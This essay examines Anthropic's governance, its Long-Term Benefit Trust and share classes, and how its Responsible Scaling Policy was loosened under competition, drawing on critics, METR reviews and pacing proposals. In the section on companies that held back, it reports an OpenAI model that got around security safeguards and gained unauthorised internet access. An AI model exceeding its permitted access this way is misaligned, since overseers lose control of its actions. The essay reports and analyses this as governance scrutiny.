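Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than the price. But they also decide how to strike the balance, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

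The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to choose most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees whom the company tries to keep free of any financial interest in it. In 2023, Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the Trust. The stock pays no profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove directors, a power they gained gradually as time passed and the company raised more money. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original schedule, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. It now has the right to elect four of seven. Its appointees have included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

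The main objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the terms, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the supermajority had to be or whether a few big investors could form one. If they could, the trustees would have power only until they used it in a way those investors disliked, and knowing this might deter them from trying.

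Anthropic had already answered this criticism by calling the Trust an experiment and the supermajority a failsafe, in case it had designed the Trust badly and needed to correct it. It said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. This is a fair reason to allow amendments, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret.

Samuel's more practical reason for doubting such arrangements was what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Its nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had fired him then left the board. Jack Clark expressed a similar doubt about governance in his remark about warped corporate incentives. Directors whom the Trust elects could face a similar staff revolt,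 since employees who own shares would lose money if a safety decision hurt the company.

### Who controls Anthropic now

The listing changed who could overrule the Trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described the new classes of stock, of which these are the most important:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
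|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| T | The Trust, through one share | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Outside investors can't outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google can hardly vote, which largely answers the fear that investors would take over. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it, and he expects the Trust to run the company after that. Until then, the Trust is a weak check on the founders. They may resist shareholders who want quick profits, but they could also decide for themselves that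 Anthropic must release a model to keep up with its rivals.

The choice of trustees raises another doubt. Four of the five seats are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

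The trustees are distinguished people, but Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. A trustee can judge an executive's honesty without being an AI researcher, but would need good technical advice to judge whether a model is dangerous. The Trust's independence is also open to question. Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee, and he later became the company's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee, but trustees who might later want a job at Anthropic have a reason not to upset its managers.

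In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees a better way to get technical advice by issuing version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, which estimate the dangers of its models. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and must also brief the trustees regularly. These provisions could help the Trust notice a problem before it has to decide whether to replace a director, but Anthropic could remove them by revising the policy again.

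## Safety commitments under competition

If Samuel is right, a promise to stop while rivals continue should be the hardest kind to keep under competition. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It withdrew the promise in February 2026, for a reason much like the one Samuel gives.

### The original pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's 2023 pledge as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. To apply the pledge, Anthropic defined capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, and required safeguards for each.

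The safeguards came in graded sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model had to meet at least ASL-2. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon needed ASL-3, which was meant to prevent misuse and theft by attackers not working for a government. A model that could dramatically speed up AI research needed at least ASL-4 security, which would have to keep out government attackers too.

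Anthropic would test a model fully once it was far enough ahead of the last one tested, or once six months of smaller improvements had built up. If the testers couldn't show that the model was well below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic then needed either the stronger safeguards or stopgaps that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before 2026. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That May, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 had to protect against, partly because few employees were in a position to steal a model. Days later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, though it still hadn't specified what ASL-4 would involve.

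On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model could not yet do all the work of a junior researcher, but wrote that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that could do this work would have required only ASL-3 security and a written safety case. The next threshold for AI research required security against governments. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the February 10 assessment.

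### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can dramatically speed up research, security against governments is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central logs of its AI development, have AI search those logs for suspicious behaviour, and examine its models for dangerous tendencies. It hopes to meet the industry recommendations too but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

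Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. A risk report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

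Anthropic explained the rewrite by pointing to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. He saw little sense in the company binding only itself while its competitors raced ahead.

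This is close to Samuel's reasoning, and it came from the company she was criticising. But she treats giving way to competitive pressure as an ethical failure caused by the market, while Anthropic argues that holding back alone could make the world less safe, so giving way may be the responsible choice.

The argument for Anthropic competing at the frontier holds only if its rivals are less careful than it is and its presence there does more good than the extra competition does harm. Both are possible. But any developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop developing frontier models.

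### When Anthropic would still stop

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. These commitments are in Appendix A of the policy, where a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
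| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no commitment for a close race in which at least one competitor can't show that its models are safe. Samuel was writing about that situation, in which delaying would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic has promised to delay only when it has a long lead or its rivals are all being careful too, cases in which it would lose less by waiting.

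Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. None of the revisions restored the unconditional pledge, though since April the company has said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations as well. Version 3.4 also clarifies that Anthropic would not count its threshold for automated research as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but overall progress was no faster than before.

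### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite. He argued that the old design was flawed and that rigid commitments distort safety work. Anthropic's experience supports his point about rigid commitments. It originally had to test its models every three months, and found that this made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It once finished three days late and thought the delay improved the tests. It then changed the interval to six months.

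Karnofsky also credited the RSP with producing stronger defences against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. This achievement is an argument for the old policy, because ASL-3 gave Anthropic a strong reason to build those defences. Without them, it couldn't freely release a model that had crossed the threshold.

The roadmap is supposed to provide a similar push, and some evidence suggests it can. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. However, the company could pursue this research project without holding back a model, so it is a weak test of whether the company will keep its public goals under competition.

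His claim that a unilateral pause was never a core goal of the policy is the hardest part of his defence to accept. It may well be true of what the policy's designers intended. But Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it attached no condition about what other companies did. People who joined or trusted the company because of that promise had understood it correctly.

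Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking its commitments. In its defence, the company had always called the RSP a living document, and it announced the change openly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old rules. Still, a pledge doesn't protect the public much if the company can withdraw it on seeing what keeping it would require. SB 53 doesn't fix this, since it largely lets the company decide what its published protocol contains.

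The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reached a mixed verdict on version 3.0. That seems fair. Outsiders now get regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and sometimes an independent review of them, but they have lost the assurance that the company would stop if the risks were too high.

### The threshold and the outside reviews

The change soon had practical consequences. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it was uncertain.

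Anthropic defined the threshold as AI progress at double the usual speed, probably because of automation. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold and required Anthropic to have security against governments before training or deploying a model that crossed it. Under the current policy, the company must carry out its own security projects and monitoring, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. Appendix A might also require a delay, but only if Anthropic's competitors are clearly far behind or all demonstrably careful. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications.

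METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has given outsiders a way to check Anthropic's judgement. The company's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was unlikely. The argument began with the claim that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly. In October, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

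If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. That is not very reassuring for a company that expects its models to improve faster and faster.

In November, METR reviewed the report's claims about the speed of research. According to Zinner, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With the numbers this close, Anthropic uses its own judgement to decide when its stricter duties begin. The reviews make that judgement easier to criticise, but METR can't stop a model.

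### Companies that held back

AI companies can still show restraint under competition. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The pause lasted about eleven days. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

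These decisions meant OpenAI gave up a flagship release in a close race. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the gap lasted only weeks. The training pause also followed an incident that would have been hard to ignore.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks to make its models harder to steal and improve their alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

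Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although Samuel's account suggests that investors would punish the six-week delay. The rise doesn't prove that investors like caution, because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had spread that weekend and may have excited them. But it does suggest that they didn't see the delay as a serious loss. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying training, so it wasn't keeping a finished product from its customers.

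Anthropic also faced public pressure to be more careful. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a statement criticising the company's risk-taking came out the day before its stock market listing and now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. A company that markets itself as careful can lose staff and reputation by looking reckless, so it has a commercial reason to be careful, which Samuel leaves out.

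Anthropic took a larger risk in February 2026, the same week it issued version 3.0. The Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei explained why in a public statement. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

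Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said kept similar limits. So Anthropic had refused even though a rival was ready to take its place, yet that same week it cited this circumstance as a reason not to promise a pause. Anthropic risked losing customers by refusing, but a long pause could make it lose its place at the frontier, which it seems much less willing to give up.

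### The case for binding rules

Amodei now accepts most of Samuel's remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that developers must slow down so that safety work can catch up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

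Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the incentives but asked why the industry, and Amodei in particular, should set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Its prospectus, a month later, supported Karpf's doubts. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. In this process, which Amodei most wants to restrain, AI models build their own more capable successors.

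Amodei's answer came with the November delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one.

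Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the wait that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the law should require of everyone. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, and it is what one would expect from a firm that worries about losing its lead. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment, so the company may lengthen the wait.

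Amodei has also moved away from Anthropic's July 2024 position on SB 1047, which was to rely mostly on liability after a catastrophe. He now writes that liability isn't enough and that the country also needs regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with this and with Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

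Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Anthropic should be in the race. Amodei defends what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads its rivals to become more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor bargain, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard he considers far too low.

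OpenAI's leaders are asking for limits too. Lotz reported that on the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal fits the collective action problem well.

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford audits and risk assessments that a small competitor may not be able to, and rules that slow everyone could help today's leaders stay ahead. But the speed limit doesn't fit the charge well. It would most restrict whichever company had the most powerful model, and followers would gain ground if they didn't have to wait for models that merely caught up. Anthropic has also suggested sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

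Amodei may still want these rules partly because they suit his company. That would be a reason for legislators to write the details themselves and check who gains from each, but not a reason to let the companies set their own pace.
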